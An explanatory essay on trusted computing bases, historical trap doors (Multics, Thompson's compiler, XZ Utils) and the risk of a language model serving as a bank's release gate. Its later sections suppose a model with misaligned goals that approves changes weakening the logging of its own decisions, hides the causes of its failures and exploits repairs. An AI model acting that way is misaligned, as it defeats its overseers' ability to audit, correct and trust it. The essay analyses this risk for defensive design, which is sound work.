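# Buggy trusted code and trusted components that might pursue their own goals

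## What does it mean for a component to be trusted?

In computer security, a trusted component is one that the security of the whole system depends on. Examples include the kernel of an operating system (the core program that controls memory and hardware) and the program at a bank that checks whether a payment order carries the right signatures. If a trusted component fails, an attacker may be able to read, change or steal what the system should protect. Engineers usually expect such failures to come from mistakes in building the component, so they try to keep trusted components few and simple to make the mistakes easier to find.

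Companies now give some of these jobs to language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude. Language models also make mistakes, but AI safety researchers think training might also leave a model with goals its developers never intended. A component with such goals could fail selectively, when failing would advance those goals. To decide whether that possibility is reason enough to keep models out of every trusted position, we first need to know what security engineers mean by "trust", which is narrower than the everyday meaning.

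### Policy, trusted computing base and trust boundary

A system is secure only relative to a security policy, which defines what the system must never allow, and to whom. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* (Lampson, 1990) groups the needs behind such policies into four kinds: secrecy (who may read information), integrity (how information may change), accountability (who did what) and availability (whether the service responds promptly). Armed forces care most about secrecy, while a bank cares more about integrity and accountability, because money should move only by fixed procedures and on the instructions of authorised people. The same code can therefore be secure for one organisation and insecure for another that needs something different from it.

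Lampson counted a component as trusted if it has to work for the system to meet its specification. Together these components form the trusted computing base, or TCB, which contains every part whose failure could break the security policy. If the bank's signature checker is in the TCB, the operating system and processor it runs on are too, because the checker can't work unless they do. Lampson gave a lift as an example of good design. The software that schedules several lifts and answers calls from different floors can be very complicated, because a separate brake stops the lift whenever it exceeds a fixed speed. The brake depends on nothing else, so it is the only component trusted for passenger safety. Lampson kept the term TCB for hardware and software, but noted that a system also depends on people, such as the officers who authorise its users, and that some of them must be trusted too.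 The same test applies to them, so we can include them as well.

One job inside the TCB matters more than the others here, which is deciding whether a request goes ahead. In 1972 a study by James P. Anderson's firm for the US Air Force introduced the idea of a reference monitor, a guard that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data against a list of what each may do. The Department of Defense (1985) adopted the study's three requirements in its criteria for evaluating computer systems, known as the Orange Book:

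- The guard must always be invoked. If one path to the data leads around it, the guard does not protect that data.
- It must be tamperproof, so that nobody whom it restrains can alter it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it, and to be sure that their analysis and tests are complete.

The guard has to be small because otherwise nobody could establish the other two properties. Doing so means examining all the code that could open a path around the guard and everything that can write to the guard's memory. This work grows faster than the code does because parts interact. Ten parts make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The Department of Defense therefore warned that confidence in a TCB gets harder to justify as the amount of code in it increases. For its second-highest class of system, according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), the department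 requires designers to leave out of the TCB any code that isn't needed to enforce the policy. In Lampson's example, staff in a purchasing department may write orders in a large and complicated word processor, and only a simple program has to be trusted, provided that it displays the finished order and asks for confirmation.

A TCB also needs a trust boundary, a line across which a system must check data or requests because it relies less on the other side. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives examples such as the line between the public internet and a private network, or between an ordinary program's memory and the kernel's. Requests that cross such a line often need authentication, and the system may have to validate or block the data that comes with them. The term "trust boundary" is newer than "TCB". The post *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* on the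 Shostack + Friends Blog traces it to the 2003 edition of a programming manual, *Writing Secure Code*, whose 2002 edition did not have it. The designer decides where the boundary runs. Checks take time and money, so there is always some pressure to move a useful component inside the boundary, where there are fewer checks to stop its failures.

"Trusted" means relied upon, while "trustworthy" means deserving that reliance, and a component can easily be trusted without being trustworthy. Bellovin (2015), in *What Must We Trust?*, gave the example of the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Every program on a system passes through a compiler, so a fault there can end up in any of them. Engineers went on using compilers even though Bellovin considered them "too huge to be trustworthy". The manual page alone for gcc, a widely used compiler, runs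 to about 90,000 words, and the code is far longer. Bellovin doubted that the idea of a TCB had ever been satisfactory, because so much of a real system falls under it, but he knew of no good replacement.

### Language models as components

A language model is a program that reads text and computes how likely each possible token, or fragment of text, is to come next. It computes this using its weights, a very large set of stored numbers. Meta's Llama3-70B has about 70 billion of them. Engineers don't choose the weights' values. Training starts with random values and adjusts them over a huge amount of text, so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Further training then favours the kinds of answer the developers want. To produce a sentence, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, but a yes-or-no decision needs only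 one token. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), researchers showed Llama3-70B a software change and had it answer 1 or 0 to whether the change could cause an outage. They then turned the model's raw scores for the two tokens into a single risk score. The standard conversion, for scores z₁ and z₀, is e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₀), so scores of 3 and 1 would give a risk of about 0.88. The operator sets a threshold above which the system blocks the change, asks for more review or gives a warning.

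A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software carries out parts of that text as actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and feeds the results back to the model, repeating until the task is finished. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called RACER. It does a well-defined job, such as removing code that no longer does anything, by writing the change in an isolated environment, running checks and submitting the result. If a check fails or a reviewer comments, it revises the change. At the time of the study, about 3,000 of its changes entered Meta's code base each week, 59 percent of them without human revisions. The damage an agent can do depends heavily on which actions the surrounding software will carry out.

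The weights of a model do not explain its behaviour in the way that source code explains a program's. If a program refuses any change that lacks two signatures, a reviewer can find the line that enforces this, delete it and predict what will happen. A language model that refuses the same changes has no such line. Its refusal comes from the combined effect of a great many numbers, which also take part in other things the model does. Anyone who holds the weights can look at each one and repeat every multiplication, but nobody has a full translation of the numbers into rules. Engineers use substitutes instead. The *Preliminary Study* uses attention to highlight the lines behind a risk score. Attention is a set of values, computed for each input, that indicate how strongly the model draws on each part of the text. The study treats it only as a practical proxy for an explanation. This is a worse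 position than the one Bellovin described, because a programmer can open any page of gcc's code and read it, even though the code is too long for anyone to check all of it.

A model has misaligned goals if it has a stable tendency to steer towards outcomes that its developers and operators did not intend. This is a claim about behaviour, and implies nothing about consciousness or feeling. Chess players similarly say that a program is after their queen, meaning that if they block one line of attack, it will find another. Suppose a model vets software changes and decides them all correctly, except that it approves any that would weaken the record of its own decisions. These changes might delete a line, alter a setting or add a library, and have only their effect in common. A model that was just bad at handling long files would instead make mistakes on long files, whatever the files did. A single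 strange approval is poor evidence of a goal, because it doesn't show that the tendency is stable.

### The release gate

Suppose a bank's engineers change its payment software 10,000 times a year. A component called the release gate reads each change and approves or refuses it before it goes live. Ten of the year's changes are critical; for example, they might touch the code that controls who can authorise a transfer. A wrong decision costs the bank 10 million dollars on a critical change and 10,000 dollars on any other. If the gate got every decision wrong, the ten critical ones would cost 100 million dollars and the other 9,990 would cost 99.9 million, so about half of the potential loss comes from 0.1% of the decisions.

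The figures are invented, but the volume of changes is modest for the industry. *Implementing technology change*, a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, covered more than a million changes at financial firms in 2019 and found an average of 35,000 per firm. Of all changes, 1.6 percent led to an incident, as did 3.8 percent of those that firms classed as major.

The bank could build the gate as a short program that checks that two named engineers signed the change, that the tests passed and that no file on a protected list was touched. The program would need only a few hundred lines, which a careful colleague could read in an afternoon. But as Adams and colleagues observe, static checks of this kind cannot determine what a code change does, so a harmful change that met all these conditions would pass.

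A human reviewer can read the code and ask what it is for, but it is less certain how much protection this gives in practice. The FCA found that change advisory boards, the committees that review major changes, approved over 90 percent of the changes they reviewed. At some firms the board had not rejected a single change all year. Major changes were causing incidents at more than twice the overall rate despite the extra scrutiny, and the FCA questioned how effective the boards were. The high approval rate alone doesn't show that the boards were ineffective, since engineers may bring them only sound work.

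The remaining option is a language model, which can read a change and never has a backlog. Meta has moved towards this in steps. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) reports on models that score how likely a change is to cause a severe fault. A conventional statistical model, set to hold back the riskiest 5 percent of changes, caught 18.7 percent of the severe faults. Language models tuned for the task caught between 1.05 and 1.52 times as many, depending on the threshold. Adams and colleagues describe a later system, RADAR, in which a language model also reviews the code. The model accepts a change only if its confidence score is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change falls into a category that Meta has listed as safe. RADAR also applies other filters. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and passed more than 331,000 into the code base. For approved uses of RACER, one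 model writes the change and another reviews it, and no human needs to look at it.

Changes that went through RADAR caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes. This is little evidence of whether the model reviews better than a person would, because the filters select low-risk changes. Meta also doesn't let RADAR handle human-written changes to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on corporate financial reporting. A bank's payment software would be similar to that excluded code.

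Whichever version the bank picks, the gate belongs to the TCB. Suppose the policy is that no change may go live if it would allow money to leave an account without proper authority. Lampson's test is whether the policy would still hold if the component did not work. Here it would not, because the gate's approval lets a change through and nothing checks the change afterward. A reviewer is equally trusted in this sense whether it is excellent or careless. The two versions differ in how much else they add to the TCB. The rule-checking program adds its compiler and operating system. The language model adds the servers it runs on, the file that holds its weights, the software that turns its output into an approval, and the training that produced the weights.

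Ordinary engineering around the gate can meet two of the three requirements on a reference monitor, by forcing every change to pass through it and by stopping the bank's programmers from altering a rule file or a set of weights. The third requirement is that the component be small enough to analyse completely, and only the short program meets it. A language model falls far short, even if the only concern is honest error. Human reviewers also fail this requirement, but banks have employed them for centuries, with controls such as a second signature on large transfers.

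A bad change can get past the gate by mistake, because a programmer left a case out of the rules, the reviewer was tired, or the model misread the code. Prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that a model should treat only as data, exploits this kind of weakness. A bad change can also get past because someone planted a trap door in the gate that approves any change carrying a secret mark. Finally, the gate can approve a bad change because the change's effects serve the gate's own goals. A few hundred lines of rules can't fail in this last way, but a human reviewer may have private reasons for an approval, and a language model might have misaligned goals.

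## Did classic computer security assume that trusted code fails only by error?

The common claim that older computer security worried only about mistakes in trusted code, and never about malice, is half right. Most engineers looked for mistakes and little else. But from the early 1970s, a small group in and around the US military expected enemies to put hostile code inside the programs that enforce security, and some of them did so themselves to show how easy it was. Their findings shaped the government's standards for secure systems in the 1980s. Because they considered malice as well as error, their work may be useful to a bank whose release gate might have goals of its own.

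### Looking for mistakes

*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) described the early years of security work as "penetrate and patch". Analysts broke into a system, someone repaired the hole, and the analysts looked for the next one. The work rarely ended, because new flaws kept appearing and some repairs introduced more. In the 1970s, a project at Lawrence Livermore Laboratories sorted the security flaws of operating systems into seven categories, all of them kinds of mistake, such as incomplete checking of the values a program receives.

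The flaws people were finding fitted this picture. *Computer Security* (Schell, 1979) describes break-ins that Schell carried out with an authorised Air Force team. One IBM computer held restricted information about the choice of Air Force suppliers. Any user could print everyone's passwords by asking for the password file by name, because the designers had not considered how letting users print files would affect security. GCOS, a General Electric system used at the Pentagon, copied part of its password list into memory whenever it checked a login, and left the copy where a user could print it. In every test Schell took part in, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. He attributed these to oversights by the designers.

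Good engineering could prevent many such mistakes. The best example at the time was Multics, an operating system that let many people share one large computer and had been designed for security from the start, in 1965. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, credit its programming language, PL/I, with preventing most buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a space than it can hold and overwrites whatever lies next to it. PL/I requires the programmer to state a maximum length for every piece of text and cuts off anything longer. Karger and Schell think a programmer would have to work very hard to produce an overflow in it. This protects well against carelessness, but much less against a programmer who is deliberately trying to create a flaw.

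### The Multics trap doors

Honeywell, which sold Multics, turned down an Air Force proposal to improve the system's security, saying it was already secure enough. The Air Force had Multics evaluated to show otherwise, and published the results in 1974. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who wrote the report, looked for mistakes and found several. They also planted trap doors to see whether Honeywell's quality assurance would notice them and whether the company would ship them to customers.

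The Air Force team got in through an ordinary bug. Van Vleck, who wrote the code that stored the passwords, describes the attack in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*. The Multics machine at MIT, a model 645, still had an obsolete entry point into the core of the system, left over from a student's thesis. The entry point mishandled the values passed to it, and the team exploited this to make the core of the system alter itself. They then installed a tool that could read any file and change any location in memory. At a meeting in a Honeywell conference room, they handed Van Vleck his own password on a slip of paper.

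The team had rehearsed on a duplicate machine at an Air Force laboratory to reduce the risk of mistakes at MIT, and they changed the dates on files to hide what they had done. Schell explained that a trap door would keep the system open to intruders even after Honeywell had fixed the original flaw.

Karger and Schell describe two trap doors that they planted. The one on the Honeywell 645 opened only to a password, so that nobody would trigger it by accident in ordinary use or testing. Honeywell never distributed it, because the company was phasing out the 645. Karger and Schell put the other into the development system for the 645's successor, the 6180, in a routine that sets which levels of privilege may use a given file. They deliberately made it harmless, though changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous. Honeywell shipped it, and Karger and Schell then found it on the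 6180 at the Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon, the same centre for which the Air Force had originally wanted better security.

The 1974 report briefly hinted at the 6180 trap door, but the trap door was not discovered until about a year later, during a thorough security audit at General Motors, which also ran Multics. The altered routine had returned an odd error.

The surviving accounts disagree on some points. In 1979 Schell described a single trap door that required a password and went out to every Multics site. It had fewer than 10 instructions in a system of about 100,000, and he said that the manufacturer, Honeywell, could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked. The later account divides these features between two trap doors, so it is unclear which one Honeywell failed to find. Van Vleck writes that nobody discovered a back door in any 6180.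 Karger and Schell are the better witnesses on this, since they planted the trap door and confirmed that it had reached the Pentagon. They also cite a description of its discovery on a website about the history of Multics.

Honeywell delivered the trap door by copying its software accurately and sending it to the right customers, so nobody at the company needed to be dishonest.

### The compiler and Thompson's lecture

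The team had made its changes directly in the object code, which is the compiler's output, so the source code showed no sign of them. One defence is for customers to recompile the system from source. The Air Force's contract for the Pentagon machine required Honeywell to hand over the source code for this reason. The 1974 report recommended recompiling but noted that an attacker might have changed the source code too. It also described a way to defeat recompilation without leaving a trace in the operating system's source code.

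The attacker alters the compiler so that it inserts a trap door whenever it compiles the operating system. The altered compiler also recognises when it is compiling a new version of itself, and copies both alterations into that version. The attacker can then restore the compiler's original source code. After that, the source code contains no trace of the attack, but every recompilation puts the trap door back.

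Karger and Schell had only pointed out that this was possible. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, built such a compiler into an early version of the operating system and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked for a better reference. Karger and Schell recognised their own report and sent him a copy, and he corrected the citation when the lecture was reprinted. Van Vleck quotes the moral Thompson drew: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Almost nobody can follow that rule, because almost everyone uses a compiler that someone else wrote.

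### Sorting flaws by where they come from

By 1980, Philip Myers, a student at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, had divided threats to a system into inadvertent disclosure, penetration and subversion. Anderson, Irvine and Schell set out the division in *Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare* in 2004. In inadvertent disclosure, information gets out because of human error or because the system happens to enter a bad state. A penetrator deliberately exploits a flaw that is already there. A subverter gains access to the system during its design, programming, distribution or maintenance and plants a mechanism to use later.

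The Air Force team had penetrated Multics in order to subvert it. An attacker who only penetrates a system depends on other people's mistakes and may find them corrected, while one who subverts it creates the opening and can hide it well enough to survive later versions. Anderson and colleagues add that the person who plants such a mechanism is usually not the one who uses it. An intelligence service might pay a programmer to insert a few lines of code, then wait years before anyone triggers them.

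Landwehr and colleagues drew the same distinction from the defender's side. They collected 50 security flaws from published reports and classified each by how it had entered the system, when, and in which part. A flaw introduced inadvertently is a bug. They split intentional flaws into malicious and non-malicious, because programmers sometimes have good reasons to add a feature that also weakens security. For example, a feature that lets engineers repair a system remotely can also let an intruder in. For a malicious flaw, they imagined a cash machine that should release money when the number the customer types matches the number on the card. A dishonest programmer adds a few words to the condition so that the machine also accepts 9999 with any card.

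Landwehr and colleagues wanted to know where flaws came from so that organisations could decide how to spend their money. If most serious flaws are accidents, more code review and testing should reduce them. If most are malicious, Landwehr and colleagues expected these measures to help much less, and suggested hiring more trustworthy programmers, doing more penetration testing and buying software to detect viruses. Anderson and colleagues reject penetration testing for this purpose as well, because a trap door stays dormant until it is triggered. The 50 cases do not show which kind of flaw is more common. Landwehr and colleagues did not choose them at random, and warned readers against generalising from them.

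### What the 1985 standards provided for

Schell was one of the original architects of the Orange Book, and its rules for A1, the highest class of system, address the Multics attack quite closely. The Department of Defense required A1 developers to protect the master copies of everything used to generate the TCB from unauthorised change, and to have tools that compared each new version with the previous one to confirm that it contained only the intended changes. The rules on trusted distribution required a way for customers to check that what they received matched the master copy exactly.

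Comparing versions might well have exposed what Karger and Schell did to the 6180, since they had changed the object code without authority. Trusted distribution alone would not have exposed it, because the Pentagon received an accurate copy of software that already contained the trap door. But a comparison shows only what has changed since the last version, so it is little use if that version was already subverted, or if an authorised programmer hides the trap door in an expected change.

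The rules are vaguer about compilers. Karger and Schell say that their compiler attack led to an A1 requirement to generate new versions with a compiler kept under strict configuration control, meaning that every change to it is controlled and recorded. The A1 text applies "strict configuration control" to the comparison tools and does not name the compiler, although a compiler could reasonably count as part of the material used to generate the TCB. Compilers are named only in a short section called "Beyond Class (A1)", about future systems that the department thought were mostly beyond current technology. That section also says that the TCB must be designed "in a trusted facility with only trusted (cleared) personnel". The highest class that a product could achieve in 1985 therefore did not require background checks on its designers, even though such checks needed no new technology.

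The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985), known as the Yellow Book, deals with malicious developers more directly. It gives guidance on which class of system to use in which setting, and it distinguishes closed environments from open ones. An environment is closed only if the people who write and maintain its applications have security clearances high enough to give an "acceptable presumption that they have not introduced malicious logic", and if controls on changes are strong enough to keep anyone else from introducing it. All other environments are open.

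This classification affected what a customer had to buy. Under the guidance, each system has a risk index, which is usually the rating of its most sensitive data minus the rating of its least-cleared user. Secret data rates 3 and uncleared users rate 0, so a system with both has an index of 3. It needs class B3, the second-highest, in an open environment, but only the less demanding B2 in a closed one. If the data is Top Secret, rated 5, and some users are uncleared, a closed environment needs an A1 system, and the Center considered an open one beyond the technology of the day.

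The companion volume, the DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985), explains that in a closed environment the main threat from applications is unintentional error that an attacker might exploit. In an open environment, evaluators should treat malicious code in the applications as "assumed to be present". The Center added that most systems were in open environments. Its official advice for the typical military computer was therefore to expect malice, and to assume that code failed only by error only where background checks and control over changes justified it.

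However, all of this concerns applications, and the Center's definition of an application excludes code that enforces the security policy. The release gate enforces policy, so the presumption of honest developers would not cover the people who built it. For such code, the Center relied on the Orange Book's assurance requirements. It thought extensive testing, attempted break-ins and a mapping between the design and a model of the security policy would help give confidence that the TCB contained no malicious logic. Anderson and colleagues trust only methods of the last kind, which trace all of the code back to the policy and so should expose any code the policy does not call for.

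### How the idea dropped out of use, and XZ Utils

Engineers built a few systems this way. Anderson and colleagues give the example of Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, whose builders had set out to deal with subversion. But the approach did not spread. The Air Force had joined Honeywell, MIT and the MITRE Corporation in a project to rebuild Multics around a small core that evaluators could verify, but the command responsible ordered the project to stop in August 1976. Anderson, a naval officer who later wrote with Irvine and Schell, reported in the 2002 thesis *A Demonstration of the Subversion Threat* that the field then ignored subversion for nearly twenty years. By the mid-1980s companies were making systems that could resist subversion, but hardly anyone used them, even in the Department of Defense. Buyers preferred commercial products with more features.

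Ordinary practice instead focused on improving how software was developed. For example, the Systems Security Engineering Capability Maturity Model is meant to make software more secure by improving an organisation's development process. Anderson and colleagues object that such models assume every member of the team wants to produce secure software. A subverter can attend the reviews, fill in the forms and follow every other step. Some steps may still hinder the subverter, such as having a colleague read every change, but there is no particular reason to expect a process designed to catch honest mistakes to catch a deliberate flaw that has been disguised.

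To show how little skill subversion takes, Anderson planted a trap door in the part of Linux that shares files over a network. It was eleven lines of code spread over several places, and a single malformed network message switched it on or off. Demonstrations like this prove that an attack is possible, but the evidence that enemies were carrying out such attacks was weaker. The examples Anderson and colleagues gave included a 2003 attempt to tamper with the source code of Linux, an uncorroborated claim by a captured member of Al Qaeda that terrorists had infiltrated Microsoft, and a newspaper column about an American plot to sabotage a Soviet pipeline in the 1980s.

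The 2024 XZ Utils case left much less room for doubt. XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression programs that comes with most versions of Linux. A volunteer had maintained it for years, largely alone. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements and gradually earned the right to publish new releases. Two releases, in February and March 2024, contained a trap door. On affected machines, anyone with a particular secret key could run commands through the program that handles remote logins. The hostile code was hidden in files that looked like test data. A script needed to activate it was in the packaged releases but not in the public source repository.

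On several versions of Linux, the login program indirectly loaded a compression tool, so the security of logins depended on that tool, though few people would have listed it as part of the system's TCB. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, came across the trap door while investigating why logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the compromised releases had reached the stable versions of the major Linux distributions. As with the Multics trap door at General Motors, it was discovered only because whoever wrote the malicious code had made a mistake.

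Jia Tan did not need to break into the project, because its maintainer had handed over the authority to publish releases. Both releases would have passed a check that they came from an authorised maintainer. Anderson and colleagues saw this weakness in quality models, and it is why "Beyond Class (A1)" proposed vetting designers as well as protecting their code.

### Malicious people and malicious code

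Classic security therefore considered malice inside trusted code in some detail, but in every case the malice belonged to a person. Landwehr and colleagues used "malicious code" as shorthand for code that someone with malicious intent had put into a system, because they did not wish "to endow programs with intentions". The cash machine that accepts 9999 compares two numbers and does what the programmer decided in advance, without any goal of its own.

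Code of this kind cannot adapt to keep serving its purpose. If the bank changes its cash machines to use six-digit numbers, the trap door stops working and cannot find another way to release the money. A trap door like the one in XZ Utils is more flexible because it lets an attacker run any command, but that flexibility comes from the attacker. If an administrator cuts the machine off from the network, the attacker can no longer send commands and the trap door does nothing.

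The defences of 1985 relied on the fact that a person has to insert a trap door at some particular time. A clearance is a judgement about whether to trust that person. Control over changes can stop the insertion, and comparing versions can reveal it because an earlier version may be clean.

Suppose the release gate is a language model whose training left it with the tendency described earlier, to approve changes that weaken the record of its own decisions. Its developers may all have clearances and good intentions, and nobody has tampered with the weights. Comparing the weights with the master copy reveals no difference, because the master copy has the same tendency. The weights are as fixed as the instructions in Multics, but the model can recognise a change that would weaken the record even if nobody anticipated that change when the model was trained.

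Landwehr and colleagues classify flaws by origin, so their scheme would count this one as inadvertent, because nobody meant to put it there. They recommend more review and testing for inadvertent flaws, but in operation this one would behave more like the work of a malicious programmer. Their advice for malicious flaws begins with hiring more trustworthy programmers, which would not help either, because these programmers were already trustworthy. The older categories still apply if someone deliberately plants a trap door in a model during training, because a person is then responsible and there is tampering to look for.

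Part of the older approach does carry over. In an open environment, the DoD Computer Security Center assumed that applications contained hostile code and relied on the TCB to confine it. That assumption works equally well whether a spy wrote the hostile code or training produced it, so a model that stays outside the trust boundary is a fairly familiar problem. A model used as a release gate sits inside the boundary, where the Center wanted evidence that the TCB contained no malicious logic. The Center counted on evaluators being able to map the TCB's design to a model of the security policy, but a language model's weights offer no such design to map.

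## How does a failure the component chooses differ from an accident?

Suppose the release gate approves a change that lets one person move money without a second signature. If the gate missed a condition in a long file, the failure is accidental, because the error's effect played no part in the decision. If the gate approved the change because of what it would allow, the failure is chosen. For a language model, "chosen" means only that the effect explains the decision, so the model would have judged a similar change correctly if that change had lacked the effect. Over a year, the two kinds of error occur in different changes, and which changes are affected can matter far more to the bank than the number of errors.

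### What ten errors can cost

Suppose the gate gets 1 decision in 1,000 wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the year's 10,000 changes. The bank should expect 0.01 errors on the ten critical changes, at 10 million dollars each, for a loss of 100,000 dollars. It should expect 9.99 errors on the other 9,990 changes, at 10,000 dollars each, for a loss of 99,900 dollars. The total expected loss for the year is 199,900 dollars, and a critical change goes wrong in about one year in a hundred.

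Another gate also makes ten errors a year, but all of them are on the critical changes. These errors cost the bank 100 million dollars, about 500 times as much. Both gates are right 99.9 percent of the time, so their accuracy does not distinguish them.

The bank doesn't know which gate it has. If there is a 0.2 percent chance that it has the one that fails on critical changes, that adds 200,000 dollars to the expected loss, about as much as all the ordinary errors do. Cutting the chance to 0.1 percent would reduce the expected loss about as much as halving the ordinary error rate.

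These figures may well understate the ordinary gate's expected loss, because critical changes may be harder to judge. But even if it erred ten times as often on them, the expected loss would only rise to about 1.1 million dollars. The figures also overstate the other gate's expected loss, because it can approve a harmful change only if someone submits one, and the bank would probably replace it after the first disaster. If the bank always stopped it after losing 10 million dollars, the chance at which its expected loss equals the ordinary gate's would rise from 0.2 to 2 percent. Nobody can measure this chance with much confidence, so the calculation mostly shows how small it must be before the bank can ignore it.

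### Attackers already pick the worst input

A security engineer might object that the estimate for the ordinary gate is far too low, because errors do not stay evenly spread when an attacker can look for an input on which the program fails and then submit it. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, makes this point about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify users and authorise transactions. It describes a fraud against one of Britain's largest banks. The bank wanted its cash machines to work while its main computers were busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's PIN, in encrypted form, on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card encoder put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the victim's money.

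This flaw caused no errors for customers who used their cards normally. The criminal could trigger it whenever he liked, and he taught others to do the same. Anderson and Needham compared writing software for such conditions to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They called it Satan's computer, as opposed to Murphy's. In the foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier explains that a program on Murphy's computer only has to cope with random errors and mistakes.

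*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to language models. If a model acts as a reference monitor and correctly denies unauthorised access 99 percent of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1 percent. They can also use search and optimisation to find inputs that look harmless but break the policy. An honest gate could therefore lose the bank 100 million dollars too, if a capable attacker can submit changes to it. The factor of 500 would then disappear, so it would matter little to the bank whether the gate had a bug or a bad goal.

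Much of this is right. The harm can be equally large either way, and the bank has to plan for attackers whatever it believes about its model's goals. Anderson and Needham also cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters where the great majority of real security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management. Worry about hidden goals would be a bad reason for the bank to neglect prompt injection.

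But the attacker in their protocols controls only part of the system. Alice wants to communicate with Bob over a network that belongs to Charlie, who can alter any message. Alice and Bob get help from Sam, a server they both trust, whose job is like the release gate's. In one protocol, Sam puts a fresh time on each encryption key he passes on, so Charlie can keep an old key valid by sending it back to Sam again and again. Sam follows his instructions throughout. The usual repairs, such as naming the parties in every message, protect an honest Sam from Charlie but would not help much if Sam himself were dishonest. In their conclusion, Anderson and Needham do suggest that engineers also consider the case where the computer is "thoroughly wicked", particularly when designing systems to survive faults.

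### What changes when the gate is hostile

A gate is hostile if it has misaligned goals that some harmful changes would serve. An ordinary flaw usually causes the largest losses only if someone discovers it and submits a change that exploits it. The bank can make this less likely by restricting who may submit changes and checking their backgrounds. These measures help much less against a hostile gate, because it doesn't need an outside attacker. Honest engineers will sometimes submit a dangerous mistake among their 10,000 changes, and the gate only has to let through one that serves its goals. If the bank also uses a model to write changes, as Meta does, a hostile gate may not have to wait for a human mistake.

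An attacker who probes the gate is likely to leave traces. If the gate misses 1 harmful change in 1,000, someone submitting harmful changes at random would need about 1,000 attempts on average, and the bank ought to notice the refusals. A hostile gate can decide thousands of changes correctly and fail on one without any probing, so a clean test record is weaker evidence against chosen failures than against accidents. The gate can wait for an opportunity without remembering earlier changes, as long as it recognises a good one when it reads it. A trap door also waits, but for a trigger its author fixed in advance.

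A bug does nothing to hide itself, so if it produces a wrong balance or a crash, engineers can usually trace the cause. Bugs can still go unnoticed for years. Anderson and Needham mention a flaw in one published protocol that took twelve years to come to light, and an attack on one of Needham's own protocols that took seventeen. A hostile gate could deliberately hide the cause of a failure, by giving a plausible reason for a bad approval or by first approving a change that reduces what the bank records.

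The gate could also use weaknesses elsewhere in the system, since it reads every proposed change to the payment software and may come across flaws outside its own code. It might approve a change that introduces a small weakness and, months later, another that makes it exploitable, though neither change looks dangerous alone. Still, a gate that can only approve or reject changes has far fewer options than an agent that can run commands.

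A repair that would fix an accident may not stop a component that chooses its failures. The bank in Anderson and Needham's example moved to fully online processing, which closed the gap between PIN and account number. If the release gate has been approving changes that delete log entries, the bank can add a rule against deleting them. But a gate with a stable tendency to weaken the record could then approve a change that shortens how long the bank keeps backups. Outside attackers also adapt, but the bank can cut off their access. The gate stays inside the trust boundary, where it may be asked to review the repair.

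### Why a second copy adds little

When a part is unreliable, engineers often use two. Suppose a change goes live only if two reviewers approve it, and each misses 1 harmful change in 1,000. If their failures are independent, meaning that knowing one reviewer missed a change doesn't help predict whether the other did, they will both miss 1 harmful change in a million.

Anything that affects both reviewers at once, which engineers call a common cause, breaks this assumption. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

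If a model has a harmful goal, all of its copies share that goal and can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model has such a goal, and it reviews a harmful change that would advance the goal. If the model has the goal, it approves the change. Otherwise, it misses the harm 1 time in 1,000.

- One copy approves the change with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1 percent.
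- Two copies both approve it with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 1.0 percent.

A hundred copies would not bring the figure below 1 percent. The copies don't have to communicate or plan anything, because they have the same weights and read the same change.

Two different models could do much better. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of a harmful goal, and the goals always favoured the same change, both would approve that change only about once in 8,300 times. The benefit depends on how independent the two models are. Nobody has measured this for goals, but there is good evidence on how independent models' mistakes are.

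### Honest errors also coincide

Running the same program twice does not protect against bugs, because both copies contain the same ones. Engineers therefore tried N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system compares the results. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs in Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs' outputs differed. The method works well only if separate teams rarely make the same mistake.

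Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine. Working separately, the students wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more random tests and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

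Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable was right on more than 99 percent of the tests. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed. The standard measure of how far a result lies from what chance predicts was 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence.

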